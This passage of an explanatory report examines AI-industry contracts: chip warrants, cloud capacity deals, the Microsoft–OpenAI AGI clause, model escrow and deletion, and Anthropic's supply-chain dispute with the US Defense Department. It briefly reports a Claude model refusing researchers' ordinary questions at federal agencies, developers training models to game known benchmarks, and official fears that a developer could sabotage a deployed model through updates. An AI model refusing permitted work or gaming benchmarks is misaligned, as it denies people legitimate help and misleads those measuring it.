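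OpenAI was still preparing to list its shares that summer, so either Amazon waived the condition or the final wording was looser than "completed a listing". Press accounts of the draft terms differ, and CNA's version required OpenAI only to be "pursuing" a listing. If the condition protected only Amazon, Amazon could waive it without anyone else's consent.

By paying in full, Amazon also gave up its ability to withhold the $35 billion, while OpenAI's promised cloud spending runs for years. Amazon now has to rely on the cloud contract and on its 5% stake, which would probably lose value if OpenAI became unable to pay its bills.

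### Contracts for cloud capacity

Most developers rent at least some of their capacity, so the chip company sells to a cloud company, which sells computing time to the developer. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, said in the prospectus for its 2025 stock-market listing that most of its revenue came from take-or-pay contracts and that customers typically prepaid 15% to 25% of a contract's value. In March 2025 OpenAI committed to pay CoreWeave up to $11.9 billion through October 2030. The two companies expanded the arrangement twice that year, to about $22.4 billion in total.

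In November 2025 CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast because an outside company was late in building a data centre. Its chief executive said that the affected customer, which he didn't name, had accepted a later start in exchange for a later end date, so the contract kept its full value. The customer probably had few alternatives while capacity was scarce. In its 2025 results CoreWeave reported the power it had running only as a total, so outsiders could not tell how much of OpenAI's order was in service.

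In November 2026 OpenAI reserved 457 megawatts for six years from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company that uses AMD's chips. Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026) notes that TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed and expected to have more than 450 by early 2028. OpenAI's first capacity is due in 2027, so TensorWave has delivered none of it yet. The companies did not disclose the price, the sites, or whether the chips count towards the six gigawatts in AMD's warrant. The chips might count, because the warrant lets OpenAI include purchases through approved third parties.

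OpenAI depends here on TensorWave, which has to grow about thirteenfold in little more than a year. If TensorWave fails, a take-or-pay clause would not help OpenAI, and any prepayment would be at risk. AMD might help, since it has an interest in every rack that TensorWave installs.

AMD has taken on this kind of risk for some partners, according to its report for the quarter to June 2026. It had guaranteed up to $4.1 billion of rent on their data centres, for terms of up to 15 years, and would typically have to pay if a partner defaulted. AMD has also promised to rent capacity from cloud providers under multi-year contracts with minimum commitments and significant cancellation penalties. The report doesn't name the providers or give a separate figure for these contracts.

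Under these contracts, AMD's take-or-pay obligation falls correspondingly if a provider cuts the capacity or sells it to somebody else. AMD expects to use the capacity or assign it to third parties. Without such a term, a provider could collect twice for the same machines, from the customer that no longer needs them and from the customer that replaced it.

### What counts as working capacity

A neutral expert can settle most disputes about whether chips have arrived by checking serial numbers, the site's electricity meter, and records from the supplier, the carrier and the power company. The expert can also run the same calculation twice and expect nearly the same speed. Model quality can't be measured as reliably, as METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Inspecting a data centre also reveals fewer secrets than inspecting a model, and the chips stay the same while the inspector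 writes the report, whereas a model may change.

The parties can still disagree about how much usable capacity a gigawatt represents. A site that draws 1,000 megawatts from the grid has about 830 for computing if cooling and other equipment add 20% to the computing load. The number of chips also depends on how much power the contract assumes each rack will draw. If a 72-chip rack counts as 200 kilowatts, a gigawatt is 5,000 racks, or 360,000 chips. At 250 kilowatts it is 288,000 chips, so OpenAI would earn its first tranche after buying 72,000 fewer. Meta's warrant refers to a "gigawatt equivalent", which suggests a conversion formula, but AMD has not published one.

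A cluster may also perform poorly even if each of its chips works. Suppose each chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours. If the acceptance test runs each chip alone for 72 hours, more than 99.8% of chips will pass. But in a cluster of 10,000 chips training a large model together, one will fail about every five hours. If each failure stops the whole run for an hour, the customer loses nearly a fifth of the time it is paying for. A better test would run a job as large as the customer's real ones for several days and measure the share of time in which it made progress. The supplier could reasonably object that poor results might come from the customer's software, so the contract should name the test program.

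Power delays are harder to handle because they may be nobody's fault. Suppose AMD delivers a gigawatt of chips on time to a site whose grid connection is nine months late. If OpenAI's shares vest on delivery, AMD gets paid and OpenAI gets its shares, although it can't use the chips yet. If they vest on deployment, OpenAI has paid for idle chips and also has to wait for its shares. A cloud contract leaves it unclear who bears the loss from such a delay if it excuses delays outside the provider's control without specifying whether a late grid connection counts.

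A delay could cost OpenAI much more near the warrant's deadline. OpenAI loses any shares it hasn't earned the right to buy by 5 October 2030, and the published text makes no exception for a late power line. If the final tranche were 25 million shares, a delay of a few weeks could cost OpenAI $15 billion at $600 a share. AMD and OpenAI could extend the date by amending the warrant in writing, but AMD could ask for something in return.

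### When the supplier finances its customer

Suppliers now help pay for their own sales with shares and cash. AMD gives OpenAI and Meta shares through warrants, which classify the shares as a sales discount for tax purposes. Nvidia and Amazon invest cash in OpenAI. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reported in July that AMD may also invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic alongside a two-gigawatt chip deal. Other chip companies have followed AMD in giving customers warrants. Cerebras gave some to OpenAI against a $20 billion commitment, Marvell to Google, and Qualcomm to Amazon.

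Critics call these deals circular, because the same few companies are each other's customers, suppliers and investors. Their main worry is that sales funded by the seller look like evidence of demand. They also worry that if a developer fails, its supplier would lose both future orders and the value of its investment. Futuriom's *AMD Expands Market With OpenAI Deal* (2025) noted that when AMD signed with OpenAI, OpenAI had told investors that it expected about $13 billion of revenue that year and no profit until 2029, by which time it could burn through $115 billion. The deals could also dilute AMD's existing shareholders, since OpenAI and Meta could together end up with just over 16% of the company, by Realtid's calculation.

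Su defends the warrant as a way to align the two companies' interests, since OpenAI gets its shares only as it buys more chips and AMD's share price rises. Bob O'Donnell of TECHnalysis Research told Reuters that incentives played a role in some of AMD's sales, but that customers mainly want a serious alternative to Nvidia. AMD's customer list gives this some support, since Microsoft and Oracle are also running early Helios racks and neither has been reported to hold AMD warrants.

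A deal is more circular the more of the customer's bill the supplier covers. If Anthropic pays the $10 billion a gigawatt implied by Meta's deal, its two gigawatts will cost $20 billion, and AMD's $5 billion would cover a quarter. The other $15 billion would have to come from elsewhere, so most of the order would still depend on someone other than AMD judging the chips worth buying. At AMD's recent share price, the OpenAI warrant could cover the whole cost of the chips. OpenAI still has to pay first, which limits AMD's cash risk, but its purchases are weaker evidence of how much it values the chips.

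The warrant is also a weaker incentive in a downturn. If demand for AI fell and AMD's shares dropped below the remaining targets, buying another gigawatt might earn OpenAI nothing, just when AMD most needed the order. Weak demand would also make partners more likely to default on the leases AMD has guaranteed, so AMD could be paying rent on data centres that nobody wants to use while its own sales were falling.

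## What happens when a contract turns on a milestone nobody can measure?

Nobody can measure whether an AI system has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to match or beat people at most intellectual tasks. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies reportedly redefined the milestone in 2023, changed who would judge it in 2025, and replaced it with dates and a cap on payments in April 2026.

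### OpenAI's original right to decide

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion and would become its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows that wording through later announcements. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit that meant to develop AGI for everyone's benefit. According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, it insisted that exclusive rights return to it once it achieved AGI.

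The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer, brought against OpenAI. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." The wording comes almost unchanged from OpenAI's charter, a statement of purpose that contains no test for AGI.

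TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes the clause as a vague trigger that only OpenAI could invoke. Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would then have lost. Willison writes that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would have become void, while the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) says only that the exclusivity clause would no longer bind OpenAI.

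Microsoft probably gave up little by accepting this in 2019, when AGI seemed remote. By early 2023 it had invested about $13 billion and was building its AI products on OpenAI's models. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified at the Musk trial that the company had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and that he had wanted to secure access to the resulting intellectual property. OpenAI could have ended much of that access by declaring that it had achieved AGI, and Microsoft had no agreed way to refute the declaration.

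### A definition in dollars

The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test for AGI. The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* pointed out that this seemed to put the milestone far off, since OpenAI was still years from its first annual profit.

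The profit test may be no easier to prove than a comparison with human workers, because its reported wording concerns the *ability* to generate profit. Accounts show what a company has earned, but proving ability requires a forecast. OpenAI could have presented a plausible forecast long before it earned the money, and Microsoft could have refused to accept it until the profits appeared.

The milestone might also have become harder to reach over time. A Microsoft board memo from January 2023 set the company's target return at $92 billion. According to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial defends partnership with OpenAI*, that amount was to rise with inflation and by another 20% a year from 2025 until OpenAI had paid it. Four increases of 20% would take $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the definition of AGI tracked what OpenAI owed its investors, each year of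 delay would have raised the threshold.

The new test therefore shifted the risk towards OpenAI, which was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters. Those payments would essentially end with AGI. If OpenAI built a system that outperformed people at most work but had not earned the required profits, Microsoft could cite the shortfall to keep both its payments and its exclusive rights.

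The vague definition also let outsiders dispute whether the milestone had been met. In 2024, Musk asked a court to determine whether GPT-4 qualified as AGI, which SiliconANGLE (2024) noted could affect OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. Neither company had asked for a ruling, which could have changed a contract worth billions to both.

### The panel of October 2025

In 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure its for-profit arm. Half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended partly on the restructuring, which gave Microsoft considerable leverage, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. The two companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September and a full agreement in October.

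OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its exclusive rights, including Azure's exclusivity over OpenAI's API, until AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 and cover models built after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

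The research category also included models that OpenAI intended only for internal use. The first system to meet the definition would probably run inside OpenAI for a while before release, so Microsoft might have lost its claim to that system just as it became most valuable. But the companies excluded model architecture and weights from the category, and Microsoft kept its rights to them. Lockwood, in notes on the announcement, found the division between the two categories unclear.

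Under the October terms, Microsoft would still have OpenAI's products after AGI, which removed its worst risk. But the terms left a large sum in dispute, because the revenue share would run until the panel verified AGI and had no other announced end date. If the panel never verified it, OpenAI might have paid indefinitely.

### Who could trigger it, and who could block it

Under the published terms, only OpenAI could start the process, because the panel's job was to verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. Microsoft had no reason to start it, since verification would end its revenue share. OpenAI had a strong reason to declare AGI early, with the small drawback that a declaration would lift the limits on the size of any model Microsoft built towards AGI with OpenAI's intellectual property. The limits depended on the declaration rather than the panel's verdict, so a premature claim might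 have freed Microsoft from them even if the panel rejected it.

The panel could block a declaration by rejecting it, and anyone able to stop the panel from meeting could block one too. The companies did not announce who would choose the members, how they would decide or how long they would have. If both companies had to approve each member, Microsoft could have stalled the process by approving nobody. If each company appointed one expert and those two chose a third, the third would probably have decided the outcome alone. A contract would reduce the problem if it had a neutral body appoint members when the parties can't agree, set a deadline, and included a rule for what happens if the panel misses it.

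Assuming the 2019 definition still applied, the panel would also have had to settle which work counts as economically valuable, which humans to compare the system with, and how much supervision an autonomous system may need, because the definition left these points open. Members who agreed on every test result could therefore still disagree about whether a system qualified. Suppose computer-based jobs account for 40% of all wages, and a system outperforms typical workers in three quarters of that work but can't do physical jobs. If the panel counted only computer-based work, the system would outperform people at 75% of it and qualify. If the panel counted all work, the figure would be 30% and the system would fail.

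Reuters also questions whether anyone can measure economic performance before a system is in use, or while law or ethics slows its adoption. A panel judging an unreleased model would have needed long access to it, and probably to OpenAI's records of how its staff used the model. Embedded evaluators have had trouble getting that access even when their findings did not decide who received billions of dollars.

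The chief executives' public views on AGI show how far apart the two sides could be. Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Nadella had dismissed claims of reaching AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and suggested 10% growth in the world economy as a better measure. Each view favored the speaker's company under the contract, although both men may have believed what they said. A few months before the podcast, Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* contrasts that remark with the money that depended on the term.

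### Bargaining in the shadow of the milestone

An unclear milestone affects the parties long before anyone reaches it, because each has to guess how a dispute would end. Suppose OpenAI's remaining revenue share payments to Microsoft are worth $30 billion, a successful declaration that the milestone has been met would cancel them, and a dispute would cost each company $2 billion. If both think the panel has a 40% chance of upholding a declaration, OpenAI expects to pay $18 billion in revenue share after a dispute, plus $2 billion in costs. It would therefore pay up to $20 billion to settle, and Microsoft would accept anything above $16 billion, so they could settle for any amount in between.

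Now suppose OpenAI puts its chances at 60% and Microsoft puts them at 20%. OpenAI would pay at most $14 billion to settle and Microsoft would want at least $22 billion, so they won't reach a deal. A vague definition makes this kind of disagreement more likely, because each side can read it in its own favour.

The two sides may still settle if leaving the question open becomes expensive enough. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have had to value the company knowing that a panel's decision could change its costs by a fifth of its revenue. In the example, if this uncertainty cost OpenAI $12 billion instead of $2 billion, it would pay up to $24 billion to settle. A deal would then become possible even though the two sides still disagreed about AGI.

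### What replaced the clause

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They also confirmed that Azure was still the exclusive host for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory between requests.

Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published identical summaries of an amended agreement.

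| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Exclusive until AGI; rights through 2032, including models built after AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to research | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Cloud hosting | API exclusive to Azure until AGI | Any cloud; products ship first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need |
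| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Same percentage through 2030, regardless of technical progress, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue share to OpenAI | Continued; terms not announced | Ended |
| Microsoft's shareholding | About 27% | Still a major shareholder; no figure given |

Microsoft gave up the right to collect a revenue share indefinitely if AGI never came, and OpenAI gave up the right to end the payments early by reaching it.

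The companies didn't publish the cap, but The Information put it at $38 billion, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI-Microsoft Deal Gets $38 Bn Revenue Cap Amid IPO Talks*. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. PitchBook expects that around 2028 in *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), in which case the payments would stop about two years before the 2030 date mattered.

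### Stated and inferred reasons

In the April announcement, the companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and gain flexibility, certainty and predictability. They did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison infers from the phrase "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" that the clause no longer applies, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reads it the same way. This is convincing for the payments but less certain for research rights, because neither company has said whether the October rule still governs them. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel no longer exists.

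Exame infers that OpenAI wanted more corporate customers, access to other clouds and a clear path to a stock-market listing, while Microsoft wanted to stop depending on an abstract definition that is hard to prove. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) says Microsoft gave up exclusivity in direct exchange for no longer sharing revenue from the OpenAI products it resells. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) emphasises clearer finances and the freedom to make other deals.

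The timing best fits the commercial explanations. Microsoft had hinted at disputing OpenAI's deal with Amazon, though it took no legal action, and the April terms removed the exclusivity at issue. Problems with the definition may have contributed, but they weren't new, and both companies had reaffirmed the definition eight weeks earlier.

### Experts, revenue and dates as substitutes

An expert's determination is the only one of the three substitutes that can track capability itself. It works best when the expert applies an established test and has a role that doesn't depend on either party. Reuters notes that in biotech mergers, later payments often depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date. The agency has its own procedures and would review the drug even if the merger contract didn't exist. By contrast, an AGI panel would have had to invent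 its test while billions of dollars depended on the result.

Investors in catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after disasters, learned to avoid this kind of dispute. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what their agreement covered. Many later bonds pay out based on measurements such as wind speed at a named location. The insurer then accepts that a storm may cause great damage without reaching the wind speed required for payment. An AI contract could similarly use a benchmark score, but unlike an insurer, who can't change the wind speed, a developer can raise the score by training a model to do well on a known benchmark.

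Revenue is a good basis for dividing money because auditors can check it and payments based on it grow with the developer's success. It is a poor measure of capability because a highly capable model kept for internal use earns nothing directly. The developer also has a reason to shift revenue across a deadline. If OpenAI hasn't reached its cap by late 2030, moving $10 billion of revenue from December into January would save it $2 billion at a 20% share. Profit is even easier to manipulate because a company can lower it by spending more.

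A fixed date needs no proof, and neither side can block it. Lawyers can also combine a date with a less certain trigger, as OpenAI and Microsoft did for research rights in October 2025. Because those rights were limited to 2030, a dispute over the panel could affect only about five years of them. The parties can still game a date as it approaches. For example, OpenAI could hold back a model in late 2032 until Microsoft's licence expires.

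The larger weakness of a date is that it stays the same whatever happens in the meantime. In 2019, OpenAI wanted to keep AGI out of a commercial licence, but if it builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will still have a licence to its models and products for four more years. The public, whom the original limit was meant to benefit, had no say when the two companies changed it.

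## How is a model handed over when it cannot be taken back?

Microsoft is licensed to use OpenAI's models through 2032. When a model licence ends, the developer can stop answering requests if the model runs on the developer's machines. But a customer who holds a working copy of the weights can keep using it, and the developer has to find out and sue to stop them.

| Form of transfer | Who holds the weights | When the customer accepts and pays | What the developer can still switch off | Can anyone prove deletion? |
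|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's servers | The developer | After a trial; then monthly or by use | Everything, at once | The customer has nothing to delete |
| Hosting in the customer's cloud | A cloud company, or the customer on its own servers | After tests in the customer's account; then by use or a yearly fee | New versions; running service only if the host cooperates | Partly, from the host's records |
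| Installation on isolated systems | The customer or its contractor | After the customer's security and performance tests | Updates and support | No, unless protected hardware controls the key |
| Delivery of usable weights | The customer | At least partly before delivery | Updates and support | No |

Few of these contracts are public, so the table gives likely payment terms, inferred from what each side has at risk. Access through the developer's servers needs little formal acceptance, because a customer who dislikes the model can stop paying at the end of the month.

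Hosting a model in another company's cloud gives the developer less direct control over it. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has made its cybersecurity model, Claude Mythos 5.2, available in Amazon's cloud region for US government work. Public-sector security teams must first pass Anthropic's verification programme and meet further requirements, so Anthropic does much of its checking before access begins. Amazon runs the machines, so Anthropic may need Amazon's help to cut off a team that is already using the model.

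Apple's agreement with Google goes further because Apple owns some of the servers. The companies announced in January 2026 that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models, and that Apple's AI features would keep running on Apple devices and in Apple's private cloud. The contract is private, but Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. Google can't stop a model on Apple's servers by closing an API, so it probably relies on the yearly payments, future versions and Apple's reputation for protection. The announcement also mentioned Google's cloud technology, so it is unclear how much runs on Google's machines.

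A developer loses its connection to a model installed on an isolated system. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for researchers at three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Los Alamos later moved Venado to a classified network. OpenAI said that its own researchers with security clearances would review uses of the model and advise on safety. These researchers partly replace the logs and filters OpenAI has on its own servers, but they depend on the laboratory to show them how it is using the model.

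A customer with usable weights can also lose control of them. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a developer trace a leak but doesn't let the developer recover the file.

### Can anyone prove that a copy is gone?

A hash can show that a file is present and unchanged, but no similar test can show that a file is absent. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. Random sampling works well for finding breaches spread across thousands of records but is nearly useless for finding one hidden copy.

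Contracts usually ask for a certificate of destruction signed by an officer of the customer, which is no stronger than any other written assurance. The certificate should state whether it covers versions of the model that the customer trained further on its own data and smaller models trained on the original's answers, because "delete the model" doesn't clearly include either.

Encryption offers a stronger guarantee. The developer delivers encrypted weights that only protected hardware can open, using a key that expires every 30 days. When the licence ends, the developer stops renewing the key, and any leftover copies are useless unless someone has broken the hardware's protection. The transfer becomes a lease, and the customer depends on the developer to renew the key every month. A hospital might accept that, but an army would worry about a key lapsing during a mission.

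Deletion matters less commercially as a model ages, because a copy two generations old is worth little. The safety risk fades more slowly, because a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after newer models surpass it.

### How escrow works

Customers worry that they will have no copy of the model if the developer fails. Escrow addresses this by having a neutral agent hold a copy under an agreement with the developer and the customer. The customer often pays the agent's fee.

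For ordinary software, the deposit is the source code and build instructions. For a model, it should contain the weights, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers for the model), the code that runs the model across many chips, the settings, the system prompt and the safety filters. The agreement should require a new deposit with each release. If the developer updates the model every three months but the deposit only once a year, the customer could receive a model three versions behind.

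An escrow agent that only stores a deposit doesn't know whether the deposited material would work. Escrow companies therefore sell several levels of verification, under different names.

| Level | What the agent does | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Lists the files and compares their hashes with the developer's list | Whether these are the files the customer needs |
| Load test | Starts the model from the deposit on a clean machine | Whether it is the version the customer uses, and how it copes with heavy use |
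| Comparison | Sends the same prompts to the deposited model and the live service | Rare behaviours, and anything that changes later |
| Full rehearsal | Has the customer's staff do real work from the deposit for several days | Whether the hardware and staff will be available when needed |

Companies that sell verified escrow advertise it as assurance that a customer's service will continue. But they earn a fee on each deposit, and there is little public evidence of how often customers have successfully run a service from released material. For a large language model, even a full rehearsal of the takeover proves only that it worked on the day of the test.

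The contract lists the events that allow release, such as the developer closing down, abandoning support or failing to restore the service within a stated time. The customer sends the agent a written declaration that one of these has occurred, and the agent forwards it to the developer. The developer has a fixed period, often a couple of weeks, to object. The agent releases the deposit if the developer doesn't object, and otherwise normally keeps it until the parties agree or an arbitrator or court decides.

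After release, the customer usually has a licence to run and maintain the model for its own work until the original term ends, but it doesn't own the model. The licence usually requires the customer to keep the material secret and doesn't let it sell the material. The licence should also let the customer hire contractors, since few customers could run a large model alone.

### When the vendor fails

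Suppose the developer that supplies the hospital's note-summarising model runs out of money, and the service stops on Monday 1 March 2027. The escrow agreement allows release after an outage of five full business days and gives the developer ten business days to object.

1. The fifth business day of the outage ends on 8 March.
2. The hospital sends its declaration on 9 March.
3. The objection period ends on 23 March without a reply.
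4. The agent releases the deposit on 24 March.

The hospital has a terabyte of weights but no hardware to run them on. A server with eight chips, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, could hold the model and leave some memory for running it. If a server costs $400,000, buying two in case one breaks would cost $800,000, or 16 months of fees if the hospital had been paying $50,000 a month. The hospital also needs engineers who understand the developer's serving code. If buying and installing everything takes eight weeks after the weights are released, the service returns on 19 May, 79 days after it stopped.

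If the hospital had moved to a rival's API in four weeks, by 29 March, escrow of the weights would have been almost worthless, even though the agent did everything right and the deposit was complete. Escrow is more useful when the hospital can't easily replace the model, for example because the developer trained it on the hospital's own records or a regulator approved that exact version.

Without the serving code, the hospital would be worse off. Large models run across several chips, and the code that divides the work may be as secret as the weights. A wrong tokenizer would turn the output into nonsense, and missing filters could let the model answer questions that the original service blocked.

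A better arrangement might keep the existing service running. The agent could hold the credentials for the developer's cloud account, and the hospital could have the right to pay the cloud company directly. This avoids moving the model, but it works only if the cloud company agrees in advance and the hospital's part of the service can be separated from other customers'.

### Releasing too early and refusing too long

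An agent can make two mistakes. It can release the model when the developer was still performing, or refuse when the developer really had failed. Suppose a wrongful refusal would cost the hospital $2 million, and a wrongful release would cost the developer $50 million in lost secrets. If *p* is the probability that a release event has occurred, releasing does less harm on average when

2*p* ≥ 50(1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 0.96.

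The agent should therefore be almost certain. If the model is old and a wrongful release would cost only $3 million, 60% is enough.

A wrongful refusal does more damage each week, but a later decision can end it and money can make up for much of the loss, whereas nobody can reverse a release of weights. The agent could run the model itself and give the hospital API access while the dispute continues, which would let the developer keep its secrets. If wrongly granting access would cost the developer only $500,000, the threshold falls to 20%, so the hospital could get its service back quickly. The agent would need the hardware and staff that the hospital lacked, and would charge for them.

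For the most capable models, the developer's loss doesn't include the harm to everyone else if a dangerous model reaches someone who can't secure it. An escrow agent holding weights from several developers would also attract thieves. Splitting the decryption key between two organisations would reduce that risk, but both would then have to act before a legitimate release.

### What bankruptcy does to a licence

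In US law, a bankrupt company or its trustee can reject contracts that neither side has finished performing. In 1985 a federal appeals court held, in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers*, that a licensee lost its right to use the licensed technology when the bankrupt licensor rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 by adding section 365(n) to the Bankruptcy Code. If the trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can either treat the contract as over and claim damages, or keep its rights as they stood when the bankruptcy began, for the rest of the contract's term.

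A licensee that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties and can't deduct its losses from them. On written request, the trustee must hand over any copy of the licensed property that the contract entitles the licensee to. The trustee also can't block the licensee from obtaining a copy under an escrow agreement, but it doesn't have to host, fix or update the model.

The wording of the price therefore matters. If the hospital pays a single "licence fee" of $50,000 a month, it could still owe all of it after the hosting has ended. If the contract splits the fee into $10,000 for the licence and $40,000 for hosting and support, the hospital has a good argument that it then owes only $10,000 a month.

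Two uncertainties affect AI models in particular. The Code defines intellectual property to include trade secrets and copyrighted works. Secret weights probably qualify as trade secrets, but their copyright status is unsettled because a training process, not a person, sets their values. The hospital's right to send requests to an API might also count as a service contract, in which case section 365(n) would not apply. An express licence to run a copy, effective from the day of signing, would strengthen the hospital's position.

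A release event also should not depend only on a bankruptcy filing, because courts generally won't enforce clauses that end or change a contract simply because a party is insolvent. An outage of five business days is a safer trigger because it can happen before any filing.

Builder.ai, a London company that sold an AI-assisted service for building apps, entered insolvency in May 2025 after a lender seized about $37 million from its accounts. Press reports put its cloud debts at about $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft. A host owed that much has good reason to stop the service, whatever the customers' licences allow. But Builder.ai mainly sold apps and app development, and its failure has produced no known ruling on whether a customer can keep a licensed model. English law also has no direct equivalent of section 365(n), so a customer licensing a model from a British developer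 would depend more heavily on escrow or on already having a copy.

### Anthropic's limits on military use

Insolvency leaves the customer without a supplier, but a supplier can also lose access to its own model, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

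The department had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through Anthropic's partners since March 2025. The department and outside cloud providers tested each new model before it went into use, and Anthropic only answered their questions and requests. The department alone therefore decided whether to accept a model. After that, Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores, and the software could not block anything.

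Anthropic's usage policy for the department was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans existed only in a contract. They caused no reported trouble when the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, or when it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

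In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's new AI platform, and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since using the Act would have meant that Anthropic was essential to national security.

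Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with it. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March under two separate laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, emailed Amodei that they were "very close here" to a contract.

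### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because each law has its own route to court.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
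| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it reacted to the refused contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful, with a permanent injunction | Designation stands |

Both courts had to decide what power a developer keeps over an isolated model. Michael first said that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. The department later dropped this claim and argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged update. Lin found no basis for expecting sabotage, because Anthropic had openly stated its terms and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

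The D.C. Circuit took a broader view. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* adds that, on the majority's reasoning, the way a developer trains a model can constrain military operations even if the developer never touches the model again. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin had discussed a refusal of this kind at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix it.

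Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The dissent and the conflict with the California ruling help Anthropic, but rehearings are rare, so the forecast is bold.

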